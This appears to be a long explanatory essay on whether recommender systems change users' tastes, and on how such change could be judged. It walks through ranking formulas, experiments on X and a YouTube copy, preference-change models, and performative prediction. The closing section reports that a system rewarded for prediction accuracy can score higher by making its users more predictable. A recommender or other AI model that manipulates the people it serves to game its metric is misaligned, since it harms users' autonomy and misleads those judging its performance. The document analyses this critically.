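# Preference Change Caused by Recommender Systems: When Would Users Endorse It on Reflection?

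## How recommenders learn tastes and how tastes can shift

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a large stock, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each one. The YouTube homepage, the Facebook News Feed and Google News all work this way. Recommender systems learn people's tastes from behaviour such as what they click, how long they watch and which posts they share. These systems also control much of what people see, and months of seeing one kind of thing rather than another can change what a person likes, so a recommender may help form the tastes it is meant to serve.

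It is hard to say whether a change in taste harms anyone, because people disagree about what to compare it with. A taste that fits what a person wants today can look poor compared with what they asked for a year ago. To judge the change, we first need to know how a recommender chooses what to show and what exactly has changed when someone's tastes appear to have drifted.

### From a large stock to a short list

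*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual design of a platform's recommender as four stages, drawing on company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

Automated moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower place later. Candidate generation then cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user. On a feed based mainly on following, most candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows. On other feeds, a small model that needs little compute makes a rough selection. Ranking scores the candidates and sorts them by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order to improve the list as a whole, since the ten highest-scoring items may all concern the same story. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives a commercial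 reason for re-ranking: a monotonous feed may hold people's attention in the short run but make them like the platform less in the long run.

The number that each item receives in the ranking stage comes from a formula that some platforms call a value model. In outline it is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + v₁q₁(i) + v₂q₂(i) + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted probabilities that user u will like item i, comment on it, share it and so forth. The q terms are estimates about the item itself, such as the chance that it is clickbait. The company sets the weights w and v, and a weight can be negative. In *Recommended Selves* (2025), the philosopher Etienne Brown reprints a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues with numbers filled in:

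Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Dwell time is the time a user spends looking at an item, measured here in minutes. Suppose a recommender is ranking a documentary and a short clip for one viewer, and neither incurs any of the penalties. For the documentary, the model predicts a 5% chance of a like, 1% of a comment and 2% of a share, with an average of one minute of viewing, because she will probably scroll past but may stay a long while. For the clip, it predicts 20%, 5% and 10%, with an average of 0.3 minutes. The documentary scores 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.20 + 4.00 = 4.28 and the clip scores 0.20 + 0.15 + 1.00 + 1.20 = 2.55, so the documentary ranks first. If the company cuts the weight on dwell time from 4 to 1, the documentary falls to 1.28 and the clip to 1.65, so the clip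 ranks first even though neither the viewer nor the predictions about her have changed.

X, formerly Twitter, published its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link, −43.2 for a tap on "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of that action, not a count of past reactions. X's developers said the penalty for reports is so large because the average chance of a report is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. The weights also change. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the later releases, puts "not interested" at −47.52 by late September.

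The probabilities come from models that engineers train on records of past engagement to make accurate predictions. These models estimate how a person will react to a post largely from how similar people reacted to similar posts. Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone, and writers in Lawfare, several of them on Instagram's policy staff, point to the freshness of items and users' survey answers as other inputs.

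Some companies have begun to combine the stages into one. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes OneRec, a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou in which a single model produces the recommendations directly. Tencent's *TGR* (2026) describes one system that still scores items one by one and another that aims to replace the whole sequence of stages. The newer systems still learn from behaviour. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) lists learned models of user preference and rewards taken directly from user feedback among the training signals in use.

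### Preference, choice, engagement and welfare

Suppose a man opens a video app at eleven at night when he has to get up early. He would rather sleep than watch, and this ranking of one thing over another is his preference. He taps on a clip anyway, which is his choice. The app logs forty minutes of viewing and one like, and that record is engagement. The next day he struggles through a meeting. His welfare depends on how well or badly the evening served him, and the same forty minutes might have done him good on the night after a funeral.

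The app has a record of the viewing and the like, but not of the wish to sleep or the meeting. Economists often treat a choice as evidence of a preference, which they call a revealed preference, as opposed to the stated preference a person gives when asked. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that commercial recommenders rely on revealed preferences because systems that included people's ratings were worse at predicting behaviour. But behaviour is unreliable evidence of preference. Brown lists six possible explanations for someone spending twelve seconds on a video, including enjoyment, hate-watching and a spouse who had started talking.

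### The feedback loop

Recommenders learn through a feedback loop. The software shows a list, the user picks from it, and the picks are added to the training data for the model that produces the next list. Users cannot pick items they are never shown, so the data cover only their responses to items they saw.

The feedback loop between recommendations and choices can make a mild preference look like a fixation, even when a person's taste doesn't change. For example, a viewer who picks the clip 60% of the time when offered one clip and one documentary is one and a half times as likely to choose any given clip as any given documentary. A crude recommender might match each week's mix to the viewer's picks from the week before. If the first week's mix is even, 60% of the picks are clips. The second week's mix is then 60% clips, and the viewer picks clips 69% of the time. Over the next four weeks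 that share rises to 77%, 84%, 88% and 92%. Someone who saw only the log would conclude that the viewer had come to like clips much more. Real systems are less crude than this, and re-ranking for variety counteracts the effect.

The feedback loop can also change the user's preferences. Franklin and colleagues argue that preference and behaviour cause each other: people do what they like, and they also come to like what they have been doing. A recommender that steers behaviour can therefore change the preferences it is supposed to predict. Experiments are needed to determine how strong this effect is on real platforms.

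Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied one such circle on X. They collected the feeds of 715 American users and compared the posts with the values the users reported in a questionnaire. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet X weighted them up to 27 times as heavily as likes, and people tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values. In the researchers' interpretation, when users replied indignantly to a post, X showed them more like it. The figures don't show whether this changed anyone's values or tastes. They may also be out of date, since Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, says in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that the company has since changed how it handles predicted replies.

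The people who make the items adapt too. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms*, American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. So the items available to a recommender can change, along with the ones it selects.

### Mara, and four things called drift

In this invented example, Mara signs up for a video service and says she wants documentaries. In her first weeks, she picks them over short clips 60% of the time. Six months later, she picks clips 90% of the time. People say that tastes have "drifted" to describe four different events, any of which could explain these figures.

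Mara's own tastes may have changed, so that when offered a documentary and a clip on a free evening, she now wants the clip, whereas six months ago she would more often have wanted the documentary.

Or her circumstances may have changed. She has a new job and no free evenings, so she watches on the bus, ten minutes at a time, which is too little time for a documentary. If she had a free evening, she would still choose a documentary over clips.

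A third possibility is that the service shows her different things. Say that in the first weeks she always saw one documentary beside one clip, and picked the documentary one and a half times as often as the clip. If the screen now holds thirteen or fourteen clips for every documentary, Mara will pick clips about 90% of the time even if her taste has not changed. The mix may have changed because the company altered its weights, film-makers stopped supplying documentaries, or the company brought in new models. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that X introduced one model that better predicts how long people will look at a post and another that finds posts people read to the end.

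The service's estimate of Mara's tastes can also change when her tastes haven't. This can happen if her nephew borrows the tablet every afternoon and makes many of the picks in the log, or if engineers retrain the model and it starts grouping her with viewers who like clips. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's walkthrough of X's code, describes a profile that combines a lasting representation of the user with recent activity. With such a profile, a few unusual afternoons can change the estimate long before the person's tastes change.

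In practice, each of these events can lead to the next. Mara watches clips on the bus all winter, so the recommender logs mostly clips and then shows her mostly clips. By the time her evenings are free again, she may have come to like them. These events still call for different responses. Engineers can correct a wrong estimate of her tastes, and designers can rebalance a screen that shows too much of one thing. Only a change in Mara's own tastes raises the question of whether she is better or worse off for it.

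Suppose the other explanations have been ruled out. When Mara uses her own account on a free evening and sees one documentary and one clip side by side, she picks the clip nine times in ten because she now likes clips better. Suppose also that this would not have happened without the service, which makes it an induced preference shift. The example leaves open what Mara thinks of her new taste, and by what standard the change is good, bad or neutral for her.

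One standard is Mara's present taste, by which the service does well if it gives her the clips she now prefers. Another is the taste she declared at sign-up or showed in her first weeks, by which movement away from documentaries counts against the service. A counterfactual standard compares her taste with the one she would have had after the same six months without the recommender, or with a different one. Reflective endorsement depends on whether Mara would approve of her liking for clips after considering it with the relevant information and without pressure. The change can also be judged by how it came about, for instance whether Mara learned to enjoy clips through open exploration or through an influence that worked only because she failed to notice it.

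## What studies show about recommenders changing preferences

Nobody can see directly whether the recommender changed Mara's taste, because nobody can observe what she would have liked after the same six months without it. But researchers can compare groups of people who used different recommenders, and several large experiments published since 2024 do this. Most measured political attitudes, so they are only indirect evidence about a viewer who comes to prefer clips.

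### What would count as proof

The video service could test whether its recommender gives people a taste for clips by randomly giving half of its new users the usual recommender and the other half a version that always shows equal numbers of documentaries and clips. After six months, it could switch everyone to the balanced version for a month, then ask them to watch a few of each and say how much they enjoyed them.

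Without random assignment, people who already lean towards clips might end up with the recommender that serves clips. In two large groups formed by chance, differences in taste, jobs and borrowed tablets roughly average out, so a sizeable later gap between the groups probably comes from the recommender. Asking about enjoyment matters because what people pick from an uneven screen can change while what they like stays the same. The extra month separates a taste from a mood or habit that fades once the feed changes. A liking for clips that vanished within the month would still have been real, but it would matter much less to Mara than one that lasted.

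Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. By this definition, a colder feeling towards Republicans counts as a preference. But it differs from a taste for the content a recommender serves, since a person's view of the other party can cool while she goes on enjoying the same posts. An experiment on attitudes can therefore show that a feed changes people's minds about politics without showing that it changes what they like to watch.

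### Displayed ratings and book reviews

The earliest experiments tested how the predicted rating that a recommender displays beside an item affects users' own ratings. In 2003, Cosley and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site, to re-rate films they had already rated. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the predicted ratings, and users' new ratings moved towards the predictions they saw. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in the laboratory when they showed people an artificial rating for a television programme, had them watch it and then asked what they thought of it.

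Both experiments randomly assigned the number people saw, but they asked about liking immediately afterward. Someone unsure whether to give a film three stars or four may choose four because that number was displayed, without having enjoyed the film any more. The experiments therefore show that a recommender can change what people report about their tastes, which is a problem for anyone who uses ratings as evidence, but they don't show whether the tastes themselves changed.

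Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for change over a much longer period, using Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He measured Barrier-to-Exit, the effort a user must make before a recommender recognises that their preference has changed. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) had proposed this measure in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*. For each category of book, Rystrøm added up the stars a reader gave in each period, weighting each book by how closely it belonged to the category. He counted a reader's preference as changed if this total went from unusually high for that reader to unusually low. The barrier is the sum of the totals between those two points.

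Among the readers Rystrøm could analyse, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over twenty years. It's hard to say what grew, because the measure adds up stars and so mixes liking with quantity, even after Rystrøm's correction for how many books people rated. A reader who gives six thrillers two stars each scores 12, and a reader who gives two thrillers five stars each scores 10, so the reader who disliked thrillers appears to prefer them more. Besides, the barrier represents the effort needed to make a recommender notice a new taste, which is different from the effort needed to acquire one.

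The sample is also a problem, because Rystrøm could calculate the barrier for only about 50,000 of roughly 15 million users. These users had all rated more than 20 books and had crossed from high to low in some category. Such heavy reviewers may not resemble other customers. Readers who never got out of thrillers would not appear in the figures, although the theory raises the most concern about them. The study did not assign readers to different recommenders, and Amazon's stock and customers changed a great deal over the two decades. Rystrøm himself says he did not find a "smoking gun".

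### Twenty-three minutes on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations push people towards political extremes, using a site they built to look and work like YouTube. They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans. In three of the experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four that the researchers had drawn from YouTube's real recommendations. The researchers chose at random whether the menus were balanced, with two videos on each side of the issue, or slanted, with three on the side of the video just watched. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

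The slanted menus raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives by 12. But random choices would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the menus held more videos from one side. As with Mara's screen full of clips, viewing can change this much without any change in taste.

Attitudes to the two policies hardly changed. Liu and colleagues placed each person's views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and in most comparisons found no detectable difference between slanted and balanced menus. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. The two exceptions were both in an experiment on the minimum wage. Slanted menus left conservatives 0.03 further to the right than balanced menus did, and left moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 further to the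 right. The menus had no consistent effect on trust in the media or hostility towards the other party.

In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that grew steadily more extreme had no more effect on opinion than sequences that stayed at one level. This null result is more convincing because the survey could detect persuasion when it occurred. Moderates who watched conservative videos gave slightly more conservative answers than moderates who watched liberal ones.

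Still, the result covers one session, and people answered the questions right afterwards. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Adjusting the recommendations led people to watch more news, but prompting the users themselves did not. The extra news had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Neither team reports whether people came to enjoy political videos more, or one kind of video more than another.

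### Two experiments with real feeds on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that people's attitudes changed after their own feeds on X were altered for a week. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 users took part through a browser extension that rearranged posts as they arrived. A language model scored the political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, including hostility to the other party and opposition to bipartisanship, and the researchers singled out posts with at least four.

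The extension left every feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and moved extra ones up for others, while the comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds. The day after the experiment ended, people rated their feelings towards the other party on a thermometer from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

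Piccardi and colleagues liken these shifts to three years or more of change in hostility between the American parties. But the 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, are wide, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling. These figures come from the preprint; *Science* published the study in 2025. A researcher commenting for Science Media Centre Spain added that the campaign was at its most heated and the participants' feeds were already full of politics, so the effect may be smaller at other times.

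The experiment also shows why a later test matters. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. Neither difference showed up in the survey after the experiment. The change in feelings toward the other party lasted at least until the next day, and Piccardi and colleagues did not measure it again.

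There was no significant difference in how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they liked and reposted. On the copy of YouTube, by contrast, viewing changed a lot but opinions hardly changed. Someone with only the engagement logs would have missed the change on X and might have wrongly inferred a change in opinion on YouTube.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the platform's own algorithm instead of one they had designed. They wanted to explain why academics working with Meta had found no detectable effect on political attitudes when they replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 election. Gauthier and colleagues suspected that an algorithm might affect attitudes when people first start using it, in which case switching it off later would not reveal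 the effect.

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up more conservative on several current issues than those who stayed. Of those who switched, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed, and 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20%.

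Across all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, on hostility between the parties or on well-being. Among the 3,759 people already using the algorithm, switching it off for seven weeks did not detectably change any of the political attitudes measured.

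Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so users keep seeing them after turning the algorithm off. An algorithm's influence could therefore persist even if it had not lastingly changed anyone's mind. To test whether an attitude or taste lasts on its own, researchers would have to switch off the recommender and also equalize what people see.

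The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Gauthier and colleagues did not switch the newly exposed users back and survey them again, so they infer persistence from people who were already using the algorithmic feed when the experiment started. Those people may differ from the newly exposed users, because the algorithmic feed was X's default and people who had chosen the chronological one might react differently to a change of feed. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for personality. The algorithm may also never have had much effect on the people who were already using it.

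### What models can add

These experiments lasted between half an hour and two months, but the worry is that recommenders change preferences over years. Researchers study this longer period with mathematical models, in which they assume a rule for how preferences change and calculate its long-term effects.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang et al., 2019) models a user who has a level of interest in each item and is more likely to click on items with higher interest. Clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it, and ignoring it lowers that interest. The paper calls this feedback loop degenerate if the distance between the user's current and initial interests eventually grows past any limit. In the model, this happens fastest when the recommender always serves its best guess. Random recommendations and a growing pool of items slow it down.

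*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2025), by Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, uses a similar rule to study a common type of algorithm called a contextual bandit. The algorithm learns from the response to each recommendation and has to balance exploitation (recommending what already seems to work) against exploration (trying other things to learn more). It treats users' preferences as fixed, but in the model each recommendation shifts them slightly towards what was recommended. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns the preferences correctly while changing them. The more it exploits, the more it can make users' preferences diverge from one another.

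These results show that a recommender could shift people's tastes without anyone intending it. They can't show that real recommenders do, because the modellers assumed from the start that recommendations influence tastes. The results also depend on the rule chosen for how people respond to recommendations. Lankireddy and colleagues describe a model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022) in which people accept recommendations that fit their beliefs and reject the others, so posts from the other side would not win them over. Real people don't seem to follow a single rule. Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which more content from the other party reduced polarisation and another in which it increased polarisation.

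Curmei and colleagues (2022) used rules from psychology to model how preferences change. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after encountering them often. Another is operant conditioning, in which people move towards items that turn out better than they had come to expect and away from items that turn out worse. A third is hedonic adaptation, in which liking returns to its usual level as the novelty wears off. Carroll and colleagues (2022) instead try to use data about users to learn how preferences change.

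A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Put Mara's liking for clips, x, at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the service spends ten weeks showing her things that pull it towards 0.9. With mere exposure alone, her liking might close 6% of the remaining gap each week:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.06 × (0.9 − x(t))

After ten weeks it stands at 0.63. Now add adaptation, so that each week her liking moves by 10% of its distance from 0.9 and is also pulled back by 10% of its distance from where it began:

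x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.10 × (0.9 − x(t)) + 0.10 × (0.4 − x(t))

This time her liking reaches 0.62 by week ten, too close to the 0.63 from exposure alone for a survey that week to distinguish the two rules. If the recommendations then stop for another ten weeks, her liking stays at 0.63 with exposure alone, because nothing pulls it back, but falls to 0.48 with adaptation. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a change will last if their experiment ends on the last day of exposure.

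### How well the effects are known

In experiments lasting days or weeks, average effects on political attitudes range from nothing detectable to a couple of degrees on a 100-degree thermometer or about a tenth of a standard deviation. These averages don't show how many people changed or by how much. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations could mean that almost everyone moved slightly, or that one person in eight moved by a whole standard deviation and the rest didn't move. Movements in opposite directions would also cancel out. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the change, but there were too few participants to compare subgroups reliably.

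When attitudes changed, they moved in the direction of the content people saw. In 2023 X's algorithm showed both Democrats and Republicans more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and opinions moved to the right. Hostile posts made people colder towards the other party, and removing them made people warmer. A company might therefore reverse the effect by changing its algorithm's weights, and X has changed its weights and models since 2023. There is less evidence about tastes. According to Rystrøm, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that the range of films MovieLens users came across narrowed slightly over time, but less for people who followed the recommendations than for people who didn't. This is some evidence against the recommender having caused the narrowing, but it doesn't rule that out, because users weren't randomly assigned.

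Persistence is the least certain of the three. In the experiments by Liu, Piccardi and Gauthier and their colleagues, the longest wait between the end of exposure and a survey was about a day. Multiplying a week's effect by fifty-two would not reliably estimate a year's effect, because the effect might build up, level off or fade, as it does under the different rules for Mara.

Some research comes closer to measuring taste. Porcaro and colleagues (2024) recommended electronic music to listeners for twelve weeks and reported that varied recommendations made them more open to the genre. This makes it more plausible that a video service could give someone a taste for clips. The large field experiments also show that a feed can change how people feel within a week without most of them noticing the change. Those experiments did not measure how often a recommender changes what people enjoy, or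 whether a taste like Mara's would last through a month of even screens.

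## Following current preferences, and why accurate prediction is not enough

On free evenings, Mara now picks clips over documentaries nine times in ten. The simplest standard for her video service is to give her what she now prefers, which means showing her clips. By this standard, it doesn't matter that she preferred documentaries six months ago or that the service helped change her preference.

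Much research on recommenders assumes something like this standard. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, describe the traditional task as finding "good items", meaning those that best match the user's preferences. They note that this is close to the economists' idea of revealed preference.

### The case for serving present tastes

Mara is an adult who knows how tired she is after work and what makes her laugh. If she would rather watch clips, a service needs a good reason to keep offering her documentaries instead. The fact that she used to like them is a weak reason, and overriding her current preference because of it would not show her respect.

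There is also reason to distrust whoever would override Mara's current preferences. That person would probably work for a company that profits from her viewing. Designers can mistake their own tastes for other people's interests, especially when one option has more prestige, as documentaries do. A mistake in a ranking formula also affects millions of people at once. If the service follows current preferences, each user can at least correct it by choosing something else.

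This is a good argument for restraint, but designers can't avoid the decision altogether. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2022 review, concludes that designers make consequential choices about values even when a system adds up people's preferences by a voting rule, for example when they decide what people will vote on. Setting the weights in a ranking formula involves the same kind of choice. In the earlier example, cutting the weight on viewing time moved the clip above the documentary even though nobody's taste had changed.

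Changes of taste are also ordinary. People learn to like olives, jazz and football through repeated exposure, often from a friend or parent. Few of us would want all our acquired tastes reversed, and it would be strange to treat a taste as suspect only because software helped form it.

The economists' tradition adds that choices are better evidence of preferences than what people say. People can say that they want documentaries because it sounds good, but watching something takes up their evening. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could study what consumers choose without making claims about what goes on in their heads. If a person's choices are consistent, enough of them yield a complete ranking of the options.

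An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender challenged critics to say how they would measure whether a recommender is aligned with its users' interests. The engineer argued that people would surely rather have Netflix's recommendations than a random selection, so in a basic sense the recommender already serves them. Without a better measure, nobody could tell whether a change was an improvement. Someone replied that he was not so sure people would prefer the recommendations, because he had been trying to turn off YouTube's, which made him spend more time there than he wanted. He proposed, as a minimal standard, that a recommender is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. But applying that standard requires a way to measure whether people are better off, which is what the engineer had asked for.

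Predictive accuracy answers the challenge only if accurate predictions of Mara's choices amount to knowledge of her preferences, and if satisfying those preferences is good for her. It looks like an answer because engineers can calculate it from the logs without anyone deciding what is good for her. The argument is that if the service predicts her choices well, it has identified what she likes and can give it to her.

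### What an accuracy score measures

Suppose a very simple predictor always predicts whichever of two videos Mara is more likely to choose. In her first weeks, it predicts the documentary and is right 60% of the time. Six months later, it predicts the clip and is right 90% of the time. The method hasn't changed, but Mara's choices have become more predictable.

The rise in accuracy would be the same whether Mara had discovered a passion for short animation or slipped into a habit she keeps meaning to break. It would also be the same if she had moved the other way and now picked documentaries nine times in ten. Accuracy measures how well predictions match choices, regardless of how the choices came about.

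Engineers who study changing tastes mostly try to forecast them. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) divides each customer's Amazon review history into months and uses a language model to turn each month into a numerical summary. It then combines the customer's current state, the direction of recent change and a predicted next state. The mix of product categories a customer reviewed differed from one month to the next by 0.795 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Bae calls this preference drift, but a customer who reviews headphones in May and a raincoat in June adds to the figure even if their tastes haven't changed.

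Bae tests MEMOIR by hiding the products that customers went on to choose and checking how high the system ranks each one. MEMOIR scores 0.0643 out of a possible 1 on the main measure, and its strongest rival scores 0.0641. A correct prediction raises the score by the same amount whether or not the customer regrets the purchase.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation*, use preference drift to decide which parts of a long history matter. Their method, developed partly at Tencent, splits the history into stages where the kind of item changes or a long gap occurs, so that older items that no longer fit interfere less with predicting the next one. They report that the right item appeared in the top twenty up to 21.6% more often, and that training time fell by up to 97.4%. In Mara's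 history, the method might find the month in which clips took over from documentaries. That would help it predict her next clip, but the method doesn't measure whether she welcomed the change or whether the service caused it.

Neither paper aims to measure welfare, so this is not a criticism of their forecasting. It is a mistake, though, to treat a higher score as evidence that people are better served. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) accuse their own field of this mistake in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*. They object that the standard tests reward a model for finding items that users have already found, when the purpose of a recommender is to help them find better ones. Suppose Mara would have loved a film about octopuses that the service never showed her. A new model that ranked it first would score lower because the log contains no record of her watching it.

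Some engineers do start from welfare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) concerns suggestions about where to go, which require the user to travel even if the destination disappoints. Two people who visit the same places can differ in how far they think it is worth travelling for a good afternoon, so a system that groups them by behaviour may send one of them too far. The paper therefore defines welfare as net utility and sets two criteria for checking a suggestion before the user sees it.

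### One choice, several attitudes

Even a perfect record of Mara's choices would not show what she thinks of them. Amartya Sen argued in two papers (1973 and 1977) that observers can't work out people's preferences from their actions alone. Brown gives the example of a smoker, who may be enjoying a well-earned reward or may be ashamed of having bought another packet. An observer can't tell which. Sen proposed using other sources of information too, including introspection and discussion.

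The same goes for Brown's viewer who spends twelve seconds on a video. Suppose she skipped video x and stopped at video y. She may like videos such as y and want more of them. Or y may have caught her eye even though she doesn't care which of the two kinds she sees. She may think y is a waste of time and wish for more like x, or think both are a waste of time and wish for a third kind, z. The best next recommendation is different in each case, but the log entry is identical. Some of these cases involve a second-order preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences.

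More behavioural data should average out accidents, but not regular patterns. Twelve seconds of viewing is very little evidence, but over a thousand videos, a spouse's interruptions won't always coincide with the same kind of video. If videos like y always catch the viewer's eye, however, and she always thinks afterwards that they wasted her time, a thousand views of them will look the same as a thousand views that she enjoyed.

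The economist might then ask in what sense she prefers something else if she keeps choosing y. One answer comes from her other choices. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who let people set screen-time limits on their phones that they couldn't easily override. Though they weren't paid to, 78% of participants set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits in place to the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

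These people chose to scroll and also chose to have something stop them. A strict follower of revealed preference has to count both choices, even though they conflict. Deciding which one should prevail requires a reason beyond the choices themselves. The experiment concerned how long people used their phones, so it doesn't show that they would have chosen different content. But it does show that some people act on their regret about viewing instead of only expressing it.

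### Forecasts that make themselves true

A recommender's prediction of what Mara will like determines what she sees, and what she sees may change what she likes. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in 2020 for predictions that, unlike weather forecasts, can affect what they predict. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) informally defines a prediction problem as performative if the act of predicting influences the distribution of people and outcomes that the prediction is about. Sometimes the purpose of a prediction is to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who predict an illness in order to prevent it, and who succeed when the prediction turns out false.

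When predictions affect outcomes, a predictor can be the best in two different senses. A predictor is stable if it makes the smallest possible error on the data that arise once it is in use. Engineers who retrain it on those data will get the same predictor back. A predictor is optimal if it makes the smallest error when we judge each candidate on the data that the candidate itself would bring about. Write D(θ) for the data that arise when predictor θ is in use, and ℓ for its error:

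stable: θₛ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₛ)

optimal: θₒ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

In the first line the data stay fixed while we compare predictors. In the second they change with each predictor we try.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the service forecasts a chance f that Mara will pick the clip when offered one clip and one documentary. The higher the forecast, the more clips it shows her in general, and the more she comes to like them. Her real chance of picking the clip becomes 0.3 + 0.6f. The service starts with a forecast of 0.40, which matches her choices in her first weeks. Her chance then rises to 0.54. Engineers retrain the model to forecast 0.54, and her chance rises to 0.62. Further retraining raises it to 0.67 and then 0.70. The process levels off at 0.75, where the forecast is stable because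 a forecast of 0.75 produces a chance of 0.75.

The service can lower its forecast error by making Mara easier to predict. A clip counts as 1 and a documentary as 0, and each forecast is scored by the square of its distance from what she picks. If the service forecasts 0.75, she picks the clip 75% of the time, and the average error is 0.1875. If it forecasts 1, it shows her so many clips that she picks the clip 90% of the time, and the average error falls to 0.10. The optimal forecast, meaning only the one with the lowest error, therefore exaggerates her liking for clips.

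Some cases have more than one stable forecast. Suppose Mara's taste responded more sharply to what she was shown. If the service forecast that she would pick clips 20% of the time, it would show her mostly documentaries, and she would pick clips 20% of the time. If it forecast 80%, it would show her mostly clips, and she would pick them 80% of the time. Mara might care a great deal which viewer she became. But both forecasts would come true with the same average error, 0.16, so accuracy would give the service no reason to favour either.

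Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them. He also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

How much this matters for recommenders depends on how strongly they shape tastes. If Mara's chance of picking the clip were 0.38 + 0.05f, the stable forecast would be 0.40 and the optimal one 0.39, and the service could ignore the difference. The experiments so far don't show whether recommenders' influence over several years is closer to this weak case or to the stronger one.

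### Rewards for making people predictable

Ordinary training adjusts a model at each step to fit choices that people have already made. It doesn't factor in how today's recommendations will affect next month's choices, so it doesn't push the model towards the exaggerated forecast. Engineers can create that push when they select or reward systems for results over a longer period.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can score higher either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The second can happen without anyone intending it or the software planning it, as long as the training process keeps whichever version scores higher.

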